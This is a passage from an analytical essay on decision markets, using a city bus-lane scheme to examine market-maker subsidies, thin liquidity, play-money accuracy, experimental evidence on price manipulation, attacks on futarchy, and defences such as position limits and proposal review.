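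Real exchanges do attract trade, because some people bet for fun, for insurance or to show off. Suppose three out of four potential sellers know nothing special and will sell regardless of what the contract is worth, while the fourth is the engineer. A buyer who bids about 57 cents then breaks even on average, and the engineer can sell a contract worth 40 cents for 57. If only one potential seller in four is uninformed, the break-even bid falls to 48 cents. By the same reasoning, anyone offering to sell to a similar mix of buyers must ask at least 72 cents to break even, and the 24-cent gap between the two prices drives away the remaining casual traders.

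Andy Hall's *Building the truth machine* draws on this theory to argue that political markets need hedgers, such as a New York business owner who buys contracts on a tax rise as insurance. A reader replied that a yes-or-no contract is poor insurance because it pays the same whether the tax costs the owner a little or a lot. The objection also applies to bus lanes, since a shopkeeper who fears losing customers wants a payment that grows with the loss, and the average commute is only loosely related to that loss.

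### Few traders and private facts

Even prominent policy questions draw little money. Hall found less than $30,000 of trading in a Kalshi contract on whether New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, would raise corporate taxes. The review in Asterisk counted 1,710 markets on policy outcomes with a total volume of $1.42 billion, but three questions (a government shutdown, a nomination to chair the Federal Reserve and a TikTok ban) accounted for almost half of it. The median policy market reached about $30,000 in volume in 2025. A bus-lane scheme in one city would interest far fewer people.

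The people who could forecast its effect well are mostly the council's engineers, the bus company and the consultants who built the traffic model. Much of what they know, such as passenger numbers or a contractor's bid, is confidential. If they trade, outsiders are at the same disadvantage as the resident facing the engineer, but if the council bars the insiders, the market loses its best forecasters. Publishing the facts would help, and a city can often do that, but a company choosing between two unreleased products usually can't because its competitors would read them.

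### A program that takes the other side

A sponsor can solve the no-trade problem by paying for an automated market maker, which trades with everyone, including people who know more than it does. Hanson's version is the logarithmic market scoring rule. In the if-adopted market, let *q*₁ be the number of contracts sold so far that pay $1 if the commute is short, and *q*₂ the number that pay $1 if it is long. The program calculates

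C(*q*₁, *q*₂) = *b* × ln(e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of the next short-commute contract is

*p*₁ = e^(*q*₁/*b*) ÷ (e^(*q*₁/*b*) + e^(*q*₂/*b*))

The sponsor chooses an amount of money, *b*. The larger *b* is, the more contracts it takes to move the price. With *b* at $10,000, a trader's payments are $10,000 × ln(new price ÷ old price).

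Before anyone trades, both prices are 50 cents and C equals *b* ln 2. If traders then buy short-commute contracts until the price is almost $1, C is almost equal to *q*₁, so the program has collected about *q*₁ − *b* ln 2. If the commute turns out to be short, the program owes *q*₁ and loses about *b* ln 2. It can't lose more than *b* ln 2, however many people trade. With *b* at $10,000, the subsidy is at most $6,931. The council needs only one such deposit for both branches, because it can split each dollar into one if-adopted dollar and one if-rejected dollar.

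The sponsor's cost doesn't rise with the number of traders because each trader in effect pays off the previous one. As Wang and Pfeiffer point out, the sponsor avoids paying twice for the same information. The sponsor can also avoid paying for what it already believes by opening the market at its own estimate. By opening at 55 cents, the council limits its loss to $5,978 if the commute is short and $7,985 if it is long.

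### What a correction earns

Suppose the if-adopted price is 0.55 and a trader knows it should be 0.62. With *b* at $10,000, she can buy 2,889 contracts before the price reaches 0.62, and they cost her $1,691. She gains $1,198 if the commute is short and loses the $1,691 if it is long, so her expected profit is

0.62 × $1,198 − 0.38 × $1,691 ≈ $100

This assumes the council will adopt the scheme. If adoption has only a 30% chance, she expects about $30, because in the other 70% of cases she gets a refund and nothing for her work.

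She also has to decide whether to do the research without knowing what it will show. A forum post, *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, shows that the expected profit from learning a fact is *b* times the amount of information it adds about the outcome. For example, if a study is equally likely to move her estimate from 55% to 62% or to 48%, she expects to earn about $99 from it, or $30 after allowing for the chance of rejection. That might be enough to justify reading the council's published report, but not spending a day counting cars.

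A larger *b* raises the reward, the sponsor's possible loss and the trader's stake in the same proportion:

| *b* | Greatest subsidy from even odds | Expected profit if adoption is certain | Expected profit at a 30% chance of adoption | Money the trader must put in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $6,931 | $100 | $30 | $1,691 |
| $100,000 | $69,315 | $1,000 | $300 | $16,908 |
| $1 million | $693,147 | $10,000 | $3,000 | $169,076 |

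To make a $20,000 traffic study worthwhile at a 30% chance of adoption, *b* would have to be about $6.6 million and the greatest subsidy about $4.6 million. That is a large reserve for a bus lane, but the city would lose all of it only if traders became certain of the outcome and were right. If the market opens at 0.55 and closes at a correct 0.62, the city's average cost is the $20,000 that the traders earn.

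For a policy worth millions, that can be a reasonable price. If the wrong choice would cost the city $5 million and a better forecast made it 2 percentage points less likely, the forecast would be worth $100,000. Finding the trader is the harder problem. She would have to put up $1.1 million to earn an average of $20,000 from her study, and if the council said yes, she would have a 38% chance of losing the full $1.1 million.

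A big subsidy also means that people with little money move the price less. With *b* at $1 million, an engineer who stakes $5,000 expects to earn about $620 if adoption is certain, six times what she could earn with *b* at $10,000. But her purchase moves the price only from 55.0 to 55.2 cents, and it would take 34 people like her to bring it to 62. The council therefore has to estimate how many informed people there are and how much they can afford to stake before it chooses *b*.

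### Locked money

The $1,691 would be tied up until the 2028 survey. In a bank at 4% interest, it would earn about $138 over those two years, more than the expected $100 from the bet. The trader would still buy the first few contracts, which offer the best return, but she would stop at about 57 cents. If the price started too high, a trader betting on a long commute would stop at about 65 cents. The price could therefore stay anywhere between 57 and 65 cents without giving anyone who knows the truth a reason to correct it. This range is wider than the 7-point gap the council wants to measure.

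Paying interest on deposits removes this problem at modest cost, and so does Hanson's idea of settling contracts in shares of a stock fund. In *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets*, Shabashev (2025) argues for bets in Bitcoin, because Bitcoin owners who have to bet in a digital dollar that pays no interest miss any rise in Bitcoin's price. That may suit a crypto exchange, but few of the experts a policy market needs, such as traffic engineers, hold their savings in Bitcoin.

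Traders can also use one deposit for several bets when only some of those bets will stand. In Dynomight's plan for a hundred proposed trials, five of which settle, a trader with $1,000 could safely risk $200 on every trial, or $20,000 in all. However, each bet has only a 5% chance of paying for the research behind it. If the organiser multiplies payments by 20 to compensate, the stakes also grow 20-fold, which cancels the saving on deposits. Reusing deposits therefore makes the lottery affordable without reducing the cost of research.

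Hanson would let traders use earlier bets as security for new ones, because requiring cash every time discourages small corrections, which tie up as much money as large ones for less profit. He also shows that one market maker covering every combination of outcomes doesn't have to cost more than separate market makers for each variable. With *b* at $10,000 and even opening odds, a program for all four bus-lane contracts could lose at most $13,863. Two separate programs, one for the council's vote and one for the commute, would have the same combined maximum loss but wouldn't provide the conditional prices.

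### How much trading is enough

*Minimum Viable Liquidity*, an essay by a former market maker at Kalshi, suggests a rule of thumb. The reward for correcting a price is roughly the error multiplied by the amount someone can trade before the error disappears. An expert will take part when that reward exceeds the cost of their time, so

minimum viable liquidity = cost of expertise ÷ price error

An engineer who won't trade for less than $2,000 in profit needs roughly $29,000 of liquidity to correct a 7-cent error ($2,000 divided by $0.07). The real figure is probably higher, because the price rises as she buys, so she earns the full 7 cents only on her first contract. The formula still explains why small errors survive and why cheap automated forecasters could lower the threshold.

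The essay's evidence comes from 149 Kalshi events on American inflation between 2021 and January 2026. Volume ranged from 7 contracts to more than 11 million, but explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy. According to the author, casual traders lost money to a few modellers in 2022, and those losses paid for the work of building good models. When the casual traders left, perhaps five or ten experts kept trading for a few hundred dollars a month each, because updating a finished model took about an hour. The author concludes that subsidies may only need to be temporary, and that exchanges should open many small markets instead of a few deep ones.

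The case for temporary subsidies depends on running similar markets repeatedly. Inflation figures come out every month from public data, while the council votes on its bus lanes once. A council might get the same benefit by running similar markets on every transport scheme, or by replacing twenty small questions with one large one, such as a rule for all future bus lanes. A broad question would attract more money per market but make less use of what people know about particular roads.

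Other comparisons also find little connection between trading and accuracy. Bellwether's *How We Built a Trustworthy Price* reports that in roughly 3,000 settled markets on Polymarket and Kalshi, neither narrow spreads nor deep order books were associated with better forecasts. According to Good Authority, Clinton and Huang found that heavily traded markets were no more accurate after accounting for the type of event. Hall suggests one reason is that a market can have little trading because its price is already right and newcomers have nothing to correct. Qin and Yang (2026), in *Polymarket-v1 Database*, an archive of 1.2 billion trades, add that niche markets with wide spreads attract informed specialists.

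This is good evidence that a small market can be accurate, but weaker evidence that a market on bus lanes would be, because exchanges mostly list questions that hobbyists already follow and newspapers already cover. Kalshi's House-district markets in 2024 attracted too little money and did worse than a poll-based model, even though traders had plenty of public information.

### Paying a panel, or playing for points

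A council can also pay people for their time. Paying twenty transport engineers $500 each would cost $10,000, and the council could require them to study both branches, including the one it will probably reject. DAGGRE, a project to forecast foreign events that was funded by an American intelligence agency, worked partly in this way. *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, 2013) reports that DAGGRE had about 300 users a month and paid them a total of $3,000 a month, with nothing extra for accuracy.

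The drawback of a panel is that somebody has to choose its members and combine their answers, whereas a market lets people with unexpected knowledge come forward. Even so, a panel may be only slightly less accurate. Goel, Reeves and colleagues found in *Prediction Without Markets* that a betting market on American football was only about 1% better than a poll of enthusiasts.

Play money is even cheaper. *Prediction Markets: Does Money Matter?* (Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues, 2004) compared two exchanges over 208 American football games from September to December 2003. Traders on TradeSports bet their own money, an average of $7,530 per contract. NewsFutures gave its users points, and those with the most points could bid for prizes worth a few hundred dollars each month. About 100 NewsFutures users traded on each game. The researchers recorded the last price before noon on game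 day.

| Measure | TradeSports, real money | NewsFutures, play money |
|---|---|---|
| Average price of the favourite | 65.1 | 65.6 |
| Favourites that won | 65.9% | 66.8% |
| Average error (0 is perfect) | 0.439 | 0.436 |

The two exchanges' average errors differed by 0.003, with a standard error of 0.016, so the two were statistically indistinguishable. But football results are so uncertain that 208 games couldn't have revealed a modest advantage for either exchange. Even the average forecast in a public football contest had an error of 0.443, hardly worse than the exchanges' errors.

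Evidence from other subjects is mixed. *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets* (2012) found no significant difference between real-money and play-money markets in predicting the box-office takings of nineteen films, a very small sample, and noted that this contradicted recent research. Hypermind (2026), which runs a play-money exchange, analysed its own 1,141 markets since 2014, for which it paid €72,000 in prizes, or about €63 per market. Its Brier score was 0.119, compared with 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi after an adjustment for subject matter. But the exchanges asked different questions, and Hypermind's score was averaged over each market's life, while the other two were taken at the midpoint. Hypermind claims only that the three scores are in the same range.

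Everyone starts with the same amount of play money, so only good forecasters become influential, whereas a poor forecaster can have influence on a real-money exchange just by being rich. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues thought this advantage might offset the stronger incentive that real money gives people to look for new information. For a council, the better choice depends on whether someone already has the information. Points and a small prize may be enough to get an answer that the engineers already know, but if someone has to count cars for a week, the council will have to pay them.

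### Recognising a thin market

Total volume is a poor guide to whether a market is thin. Kalshi and Polymarket have handled nearly $100 billion between them, but Risk.net's *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* found that trades in their financial and economic contracts often moved prices a lot. Depth is a more useful measure, for instance how much someone would have to spend to move the price by 5 cents. By Hall's estimates, only 1.3% of political markets on the two exchanges cost enough to move that he would advise news outlets to quote them. In the bus-lane market with *b* at $10,000, moving the price from 55 to 60 cents costs $1,178. Depth can also change quickly, so early and late prices in the same market can deserve very different amounts of trust. Tsang and Yang (2026), in *The Anatomy of Polymarket*, found that the effect of a trade on the price fell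 more than tenfold as trading grew before the 2024 presidential election.

The council should compare the price gap with the spread between buying and selling offers. In most political markets the spread is more than 20% of the price, according to Hall. At that level, the offers around 62 cents would run from about 56 to 68, and those around 55 from about 50 to 60, so the 7-point gap could be anything from −5 to 19 points, which the last traded price doesn't show. *PSA*, a forum post about markets on whether the Pentagon would ban the AI model Claude, reports a spread of about 40 cents on Kalshi. The quoted odds there could jump by 20 points depending on whether the latest trader had bought or sold. On Polymarket, a $1,000 trade would have moved the price by about 20%. An automated market maker may quote almost no spread, so the council should look at *b* instead.

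The number of independent traders is harder for outsiders to determine. A million dollars of volume may come from a few people, and ten engineers who rely on the same traffic model add little more information than one would. The exchange can publish how many accounts traded and what share of the volume came from the largest few, but somebody still has to ask where those traders got their information. It is easier to check whether a price is recent. Bellwether averages prices over six hours if there were at least ten trades in that time, and extends the period to as much as a day if there weren't. It labels a price stale after a day without trades.

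The council can also make a small trade and see how long the price change lasts. If it pushes the if-adopted price from 55 to 60 cents and other traders bring it back within an hour, somebody is watching and disagrees. If the price stays at 60 for a week, traders may have assumed that the buyer knew something, or they may have noticed the error and ignored it because correcting it would earn them only about $51, or $15 on average if the chance of adoption is 30%. The council can at least check the exchange's records to see whether anyone else traded that week.

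## Guarding against manipulation

A construction firm that expects to make $50,000 from building the bus lanes could buy the if-adopted contract to make the scheme look better than it is. It could also bet on a short commute and then interfere with the 2028 survey so that the bet wins. Or it could trade on a councillor's tip about how the vote will go before anyone else knows. People call all three manipulation, but only the first is meant to change the council's decision. Most of the research is about that kind of trading.

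### Why a manipulator might help

Hanson argues that the firm's purchases should make the price more accurate. If the firm pays 62 cents for a contract worth 55, it gives 7 cents to whoever sells, so other people have more to gain from finding out what the contract is worth.

Hanson and Oprea (2009) model this argument formally in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*. Their manipulator cares about money but also wants the price to be close to a target that the other traders don't know. If they expect him to push the price up by 5 cents on average, they allow for it, and his average push has no effect. They can't allow for the unpredictable part of his trading, which raises the profits of well-informed traders, just as the bets of people who trade for fun do. Greater uncertainty about the target can therefore make the price more accurate on average. In *Rah Price Manipulators*,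 Hanson concludes that rich interest groups with legislative agendas would be good for markets on climate change, provided almost anyone can trade against them.

The argument depends on how much a trader earns by correcting the price. Suppose the chance of a short commute is 55% with or without the bus lanes, so the two prices should be equal. If the market maker's liquidity setting, *b*, is $10,000, the firm can raise the if-adopted price from 0.55 to 0.62 by buying 2,889 contracts for about $1,690. If nobody trades against it and the council adopts the scheme, those contracts are worth $1,589 on average, so the firm loses about $102. A trader who pushed the price back down would expect to earn the same $102, which is little reward for finding out that the firm was wrong.

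The firm can also buy again after each correction, at a cost of another $102. It would have to do so about 490 times before its expected losses reached $50,000, and the traders on the other side would have to stake almost $590,000 in total. Hanson and Oprea's mechanism may work well in a market watched by rich, well-informed people, but in a thin market the manipulator's losses may be too small to attract anyone.

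### Laboratory tests

Early experiments supported Hanson. In 2006 he, Oprea and the economist David Porter published a test with an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half the traders were told one amount it would not pay, and the other half were told the other wrong amount, so their combined information identified the right one. In some sessions, certain traders earned more if the median price was high. The others knew which way these traders wanted to push the price and allowed for that when trading, so the manipulation failed.

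In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues added outsiders who watched the market and guessed whether an asset was worth 0 or 100. Manipulators received a bonus that grew with the share of observers who guessed a target value. They tried to move prices, but the observers' guesses were no less accurate.

Porter also worked on a later study that found serious harm, *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011). The researchers pointed out that manipulators in the earlier tests bore their own trading losses and could leave the loss-making trades to one another. They gave a single manipulator much better conditions. She knew the true value and had 1,200 units of money, a third of the market's total. Her pay depended only on how much the forecasters watching the market invested in the wrong result. The eight ordinary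 traders each had 300 units and a hint that was right two times in three.

Without manipulators, the average price correlated at 0.69 with the best estimate from all the hints combined. The correlation was 0.59 when everyone had more cash and 0.02 in the session with manipulators. Forecasters in that session did no better than guessing, and those without earlier experience tended to back the wrong result. The manipulators made trading profits in almost 70% of the periods when they were active, although nobody paid them for doing so.

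Those profits conflict with the idea that manipulators lose money to better-informed traders, but these manipulators knew the answer in advance, which a construction firm wouldn't. The researchers also deliberately favoured the manipulators, and the result comes from one session of 20 three-minute periods. Still, the result shows that a well-funded trader can make a small market uninformative without pushing the price to an absurd level. Average prices were about 8 points from 50 with a manipulator and 16 points without one. In a decision market, a rival who wanted to stop the bus lanes could use the same tactic to hide a real price gap.

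Only one of these laboratory studies used conditional contracts, and its results are more reassuring. Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, told online workers how many black balls each of two urns contained, either 32 or 68 out of 100. The workers then traded in two markets, one for each urn, on whether a black ball would be drawn. A program drew from the urn with the higher price and cancelled the other market, so a worker could sometimes earn more by making the better urn look worse. On average, misleading the market this way paid about five times as much as trading honestly.

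When each worker traded alone, prices favoured the worse urn 21.8% of the time, compared with 17 to 19% when prices had no influence on the draw. When Teschner and colleagues matched workers in pairs, they found no sign of manipulation, even though either worker could have made a last-second trade. A rule that chose the urn partly at random did worse than always following the prices, leading to the wrong urn 40.2% of the time. Most of those errors came from the random draw itself, but a council that gave the less favoured option a 5% chance would make far fewer mistakes.

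These workers didn't care which urn the program used. The council can therefore learn something from the experiment about the disinterested liar in the earlier scoring-rule examples, but little about a firm with $50,000 at stake. Teschner and colleagues cite another experiment in which traders did have an outside interest in the decision, and it found evidence of manipulation.

Manipulation that fails, or is only imagined, can still do harm if officials stop trusting the market. In the experiments in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets* (Choo, Kaplan and Zultan, 2022), participants acting as managers made too little use of the information in prices when manipulators were present. Suspicion alone led them to choose worse policies. An opponent of bus lanes might therefore only need to persuade councillors that someone had rigged the market.

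### Random shocks to 817 markets

People have often tried to move prices in election betting markets, and most researchers concluded that prices soon recovered. But nobody could observe what those prices would have done without the attempts. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) addressed this problem in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* by manipulating markets at random.

They used Manifold, a site where users create their own markets and bet with a play currency called mana. At the time, users could donate mana to charity at a rate of 100 mana to $1. Between December 2023 and April 2024, the researchers assigned each of 817 yes-or-no markets to one of three treatments with equal probability. In some they bought "yes" until the price rose by 5 percentage points, in others they bought "no" until it fell by 5 points, and in the rest they placed no bets. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days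 and once more after 60 days.

The purchases created a 10-point gap between the average prices in the "yes" and "no" groups. The gap would have returned to zero if other traders had fully corrected the shocks, but it was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days. The 60-day figure has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the true effect was probably between about 3 and 8 points. Without the 46 markets that had already settled, the 60-day gap was 5.9 points.

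Some markets resisted better than others:

| Feature of the market | Remaining gap after a week: feature present, or at or above the median | Remaining gap after a week: feature absent, or below the median | *p*-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 0.096 |
| Trading in the past 24 hours | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
| Total trading volume | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |
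| Number of comments | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
| Number of traders | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |

All five differences are in the direction Rasooly and Rozzi predicted, but only the one for recent trading is significant at the 5% level. The researchers didn't assign these features at random, so busy markets may have resisted for other reasons. The pattern still makes sense, because more traders have more money to undo a shock, and people who can look up a separate forecast are less likely to treat the new price as information.

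A false price can last because traders learn from it. A trader who thought an event had a 50% chance may see a price of 55 cents, assume that other traders know something she doesn't, and raise her own estimate. Caution can also stop traders from fully correcting a false price. In a simulation with 11 traders who never revised their beliefs, only about 40% of the shock disappeared, because correcting the rest would have required them to take more risk than they wanted.

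The researchers repeated the test with 110 Manifold markets in a currency worth about a dollar a unit, moving prices by 4 points at an average cost of $15.72. The manipulation still had a lasting effect with real money at stake. Prices in the "yes" group stayed above those in the "no" group on all six days with complete data, though the gap narrowed. It may have narrowed faster than in the first experiment, but the sample was too small to be sure.

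These markets were small. In the main experiment, they had an average of 27 traders when the researchers intervened, and the researchers excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 mana, worth $2 in donations, to move by 5 points. A presidential election market is much larger, but a market on one city's bus lanes might be similarly small. Rasooly and Rozzi think their results understate the danger, since they made only one trade per market and a real manipulator could keep buying.

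The Manifold experiment also measured a 10-point difference similar to a price gap. A firm could create the same difference by raising the if-adopted price by 5 points and lowering the if-rejected price by 5. If traders responded as they did on Manifold, the council would still see more than half of that gap two months later. Traders might correct even less of it with conditional contracts, because they may get only a refund for doing so.

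### How refunds protect the manipulator

If the construction firm tries to raise the if-adopted price and the council votes no, the firm gets a refund and loses only the interest on about $1,690. If the council adopts the scheme, the firm loses an average of $102 on its bets but earns $50,000 from the work. An ordinary manipulator who misjudges the market can lose the whole stake either way.

The firm can succeed at even lower cost by manipulating the if-rejected market instead. Pushing that price down from a true 0.55 to 0.48 creates the same 7-point gap. If the council then adopts the scheme, the exchange cancels that market and returns the firm's stake. If the council rejects it, the firm loses about $98 on average. A trader who corrects the price can expect to earn that $98 only if the council rejects the scheme, so if everyone thinks adoption is 95% likely, the expected reward is about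 $5.

The forum question *Manipulation resistance of futarchy* explains that someone who benefits privately from a decision will pay more for its contracts than their expected value. Spread over 2,889 contracts, the firm's $50,000 comes to about $17 each, and no contract can pay more than $1, so the price per contract would not deter the firm. To stop it, opposing traders have to make it buy far more contracts.

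The August 2026 post *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* works out how many in a larger case. A consultant asks an organisation for $1 million from its treasury for strategy work it doesn't need. Traders think the organisation's tokens would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed. To clear the same 2% hurdle as the growth campaign, the consultant offers to buy any number of if-adopted tokens at $1.02.

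The manipulator overpays by $0.04 per token, so his losses reach $1 million only after other people have sold him 25 million tokens. If they sell him 10 million, he loses $400,000 to obtain $1 million. If the $1 million payment alone explains the 2% fall in value, the organisation has about 50 million tokens, and the owners of half of them would have to sell to him before his losses equalled the payment.

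Many owners would refuse to sell their if-adopted tokens even if they disliked the proposal. Each token is a share in the organisation's future if the proposal passes, so selling it means giving up that share. Someone who expects the token to double in value over the next five years may not sell it for a premium of 4%. The consultant gains the whole million while each owner loses a little, which makes mildly harmful proposals the hardest to stop.

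### Would owners punish the organisation?

A reader of the post replied that traders would lower their valuation of the token by much more than the sum taken. He cited the economist David Friedman's argument that someone who pays a small tribute once has no natural point at which to refuse the next demand. An organisation that lets one wasteful payment through will probably let through others. He recalled a person who asked Kleros, a crypto project, for a job it didn't need to fill. The cost might have been 1 or 2% of the project's value, but the reader would have valued the token 5 to 10% lower if the proposal passed.

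With a discount of that size, the fair if-adopted price in the treasury case would be $0.90 to $0.95. The consultant would overpay by 7 to 12 cents per token, so sales of about 8 to 14 million tokens, rather than 25 million, would make the attempt unprofitable.

The author answered that the organisation applies the same price rule to every proposal, so one bad approval doesn't remove the boundary the way paying a first tribute does. Approval may only reveal a weakness that already existed. Traders who lower the price because approval would reveal such a weakness are showing decision selection bias, which protects the organisation here, so correcting the bias would weaken that protection. The author accepted that success might encourage imitators, but thought it would also attract defenders. Owners might also refuse to sell even at the larger discount.

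The reader's argument is convincing for an organisation that faces a stream of similar proposals, because traders have reason to expect more waste after seeing one example. It helps the city much less. Approving one inflated construction contract hardly changes the average commute in 2028, even if it shows that the council is easy to exploit. The prices of commute contracts would reflect only those council mistakes that make journeys longer.

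### Promises, secrets and threats

A proposer can also write the proposal so that it is dangerous to oppose. In one of the post's examples, someone asks for $300,000 to arrange a partnership that would cost him $180,000 to deliver. He holds the if-adopted price at $1.02, while the token would be worth $0.99 if he took the money and did nothing. If sceptics sell him 4 million tokens, he loses $120,000 on them but still profits by skipping the work. If they sell him 10 million, skipping the work would cost him $300,000 in trading losses, so he delivers. The tokens are then worth what he paid, so the sceptics gain nothing.

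Vagueness also deters sceptics from selling. Suppose a proposer wants $750,000 for a trading arrangement whose terms are confidential. A sceptic who sells a million if-adopted tokens at $1.02 gains $26,000 if the terms are bad and loses $60,000 if they are good. If she puts the chance that they are good at 40%, she can expect to lose $8,400 on average, even though she thinks the proposal is probably bad. She would have to be about 70% sure that the terms are bad to expect a profit. Secrecy alone doesn't show that a proposal is bad, because honest proposers sometimes keep details secret for good reasons, or to profit from trading before they reveal them.

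Someone can change the market's verdict without trading, by making a threat. For example, a company wants $500,000 to renew a service worth $100,000, which would lower the token's price to $0.99. It threatens to withdraw other support if the organisation refuses, so traders reduce the if-rejected price from $1.00 to $0.965. The proposal now needs only $0.984 to pass, so $0.99 is enough. Both prices are correct, because paying is better for the organisation than losing the other support. A bus operator could do the same to the city by threatening to cut services if the council rejected the lanes.

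A council that refused every such demand might do better in the long run, since companies would have no reason to make threats. But a market that compares the outcomes of accepting and rejecting a single proposal doesn't measure the benefit of always refusing. For a threat to work, the company must be able to cause real harm and must not care much about its reputation. That rules out many proposers, but perhaps not a city's only bus operator.

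### Tampering with the result

A trader who can't move the price may still be able to change the outcome that settles the contracts. In October 2025 Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the crypto exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reading out a list of words that people had bet on. The bets were on whether anyone would say the words during the call, so he settled them in a few seconds.

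The commute survey would be harder to change, but not always much harder. Suppose it covers 1,000 residents and the average is heading for 40.1 minutes. If ten of them each report a journey 20 minutes shorter than the real one, the average falls to 39.9, and the firm's 2,889 contracts pay $2,889 instead of nothing. Tampering is especially profitable here because the result is close to the 40-minute cutoff. If each contract instead paid five cents for every minute below 50, the same false reports would add only about $29 to the firm's payout.

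A larger subsidy increases this temptation. With *b* at $1 million, the same price movement involves 100 times as many contracts, and the ten false answers are worth $288,900. The exchange can reduce the risk by settling contracts on the median of several independent measurements, such as a survey, phone location data and traffic sensors. Someone would then have to corrupt at least two of them.

Traders can also change the outcome they are betting on. A bus company that has bet on short commutes has a reason to run its buses on time, but an employee who has bet on long ones has a reason to cause delays. The city could forbid staff to bet on failure, but then those who knew that the scheme was in trouble couldn't reveal it by trading.

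Tampering happens after the vote, but traders' expectation of it affects the price beforehand. If they think there is a 10% chance that someone will turn a long-commute result into a short one, a price that would otherwise be 0.55 rises to 0.595. If the tampering is likely only when the firm has lanes to defend, the if-rejected price stays at 0.55, and a false gap of 4.5 points appears even though traders are correctly accounting for the risk of a falsified survey.

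### Trading on the decision

In the days before American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, a new Polymarket account bet roughly $30,000 that he would lose power. It won more than $400,000, and the timing led many people to suspect that the trader knew about the raid beforehand. Such a bet can also reveal the secret, because anyone can see the price move.

In a decision market, a trader with advance knowledge of the vote can profit without knowing anything about the policy. In the four-contract version of the bus-lane market, the two "adopted" contracts cost 50 cents together and will be worth $1 after a yes vote. If a councillor's friend who knows the vote will pass buys equal numbers of both, the market's implied chance of adoption rises but the if-adopted price stays at 0.62. If he buys only the short-commute contract and pushes it from 31 to 40 cents,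 an automated market maker will lower the other to about 16.5. The if-adopted price then rises to 0.71, which makes the lanes look much more effective even though he knew only how the council would vote.

Councillors who hold contracts are a more serious threat. Suppose one of them buys 10,000 if-adopted contracts on a *long* commute at 38 cents. New evidence then shows that the lanes will probably make traffic worse, and the price rises to 60 cents. She gets her $3,800 back if the council rejects the scheme, but her contracts are worth $6,000 if the council adopts it. The evidence against the lanes has therefore given her a $2,200 incentive to vote for them.

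A binding market removes a councillor's vote, but officials who can delay the market's close or redefine the proposal still have power over the decision. The exchange should therefore treat people who control the decision differently from people who only know about traffic. A councillor's knowledge of how she plans to vote, unlike an engineer's confidential data, does not help forecast the lanes' effects. Banning councillors from trading would lose little information, though enforcing a ban is partly a legal matter.

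### What the defences achieve

Averaging prices over time works best against late manipulation. Raising the if-adopted price by 7 points for the last hour of a week adds only 0.04 points to the weekly average. But a manipulator can buy early instead. On Manifold, about three quarters of the shock remained after a week, so an early purchase would have shifted a seven-day average by most of its initial effect on the price. Averaging also worsens the selection bias that helped the growth campaign.

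Short selling lets people bet against a proposal without owning the organisation's tokens. This would help in the treasury case, where current owners may not want to sell. The bus-lane market's automated market maker already offers an equivalent, because anyone can buy the long-commute contract. Short selling doesn't guarantee enough opposition, since short sellers can lose heavily if a vague proposal turns out to be good. In Deck and colleagues' experiment, traders could sell contracts they didn't own, but the manipulators still succeeded.

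Deposits can make proposers keep their promises. In the partnership example, the proposer saves $180,000 by not doing the work. If nobody trades against him, the organisation needs a deposit larger than that to make delivery worthwhile, or it can pay him after he delivers. Either way, somebody has to judge whether he has delivered. A deposit that a proposer forfeits when the proposal fails would also discourage speculative attempts. If the construction firm stood to gain $50,000, a $10,000 deposit would deter it unless its chance of success was above about one in six. But honest proposers would face the same odds, and neither deposit would stop a consultant who intended to write a useless report.

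Position limits reduce how far any one person can move a price. If nobody could stake more than $500, the construction firm could raise the if-adopted price only from 0.55 to about 0.57. It would need four accounts to reach 0.62, so the limit works only if the exchange checks identities and looks for people acting together. The same limit would also stop an honest engineer from pushing a false price of 0.62 below 0.59. Limits are more useful against tampering and trading on inside information, because they also cap the winnings. A $500 purchase at 62 cents can earn at most about $306, which is hardly enough to justify corrupting a survey.

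Disclosure helps traders see whom they are betting against. If the exchange published the construction firm's name beside its purchases, other traders could discount those purchases, as traders did in the 2006 experiment when they knew which way the manipulators wanted the price to go. But publishing every name might deter engineers who disagree with their employer. The exchange could require disclosure only from people with a financial interest in the decision.

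Officials can also look for signs of manipulation in the trading. In Deck and colleagues' markets, the manipulators took part in 57% of trades while they were active but placed only 22% of the offers to buy or sell. The balance between buying and selling offers therefore remained informative after prices no longer were, and the most successful forecasters followed it. Trading volume was also higher, at about 26 trades per period compared with 16. A manipulator who knew that officials watched these signs could place misleading offers, and heavy trading may only reflect news. A council that sees such signs would do better to extend the market and look for more traders than to ignore the prices.

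### Who reviews the proposals?

None of these measures deals properly with threats or missing details. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* recommends that reviewers reject proposals with these flaws before trading begins. Reviewers could require the consultant to define his work, the partnership proposer to accept a binding delivery date, and the bus operator to withdraw its threat. The paper also suggests penalties for proposers who abuse the process.

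But reviewers who can approve their own schemes and block other people's have much of the power that the market was meant to take from officials. The author knows of no other defence that covers all the attacks, and says that review replaces the risk of some market attacks with reliance on a central authority's honesty.

Relying on reviewers is less awkward for a city than for an organisation that adopted futarchy to avoid trusting anyone. The council already employs people to check whether planning applications are complete, and voters can remove councillors who misuse those staff. The council could limit reviewers to a published list of reasons for rejection and make them explain each decision. It could also let a separate panel hear appeals, but somebody would have to choose the panel.

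## Finding a lawful form

A city that took real money for its bus-lane contracts without permission could break both US federal law on derivatives and state law on gambling. Courts disagree about how far the federal law displaces state laws, and they issued conflicting rulings throughout autumn 2026. Even if the market were lawful, it would still be unclear whether the council may act on the price.

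### When a bet counts as a swap

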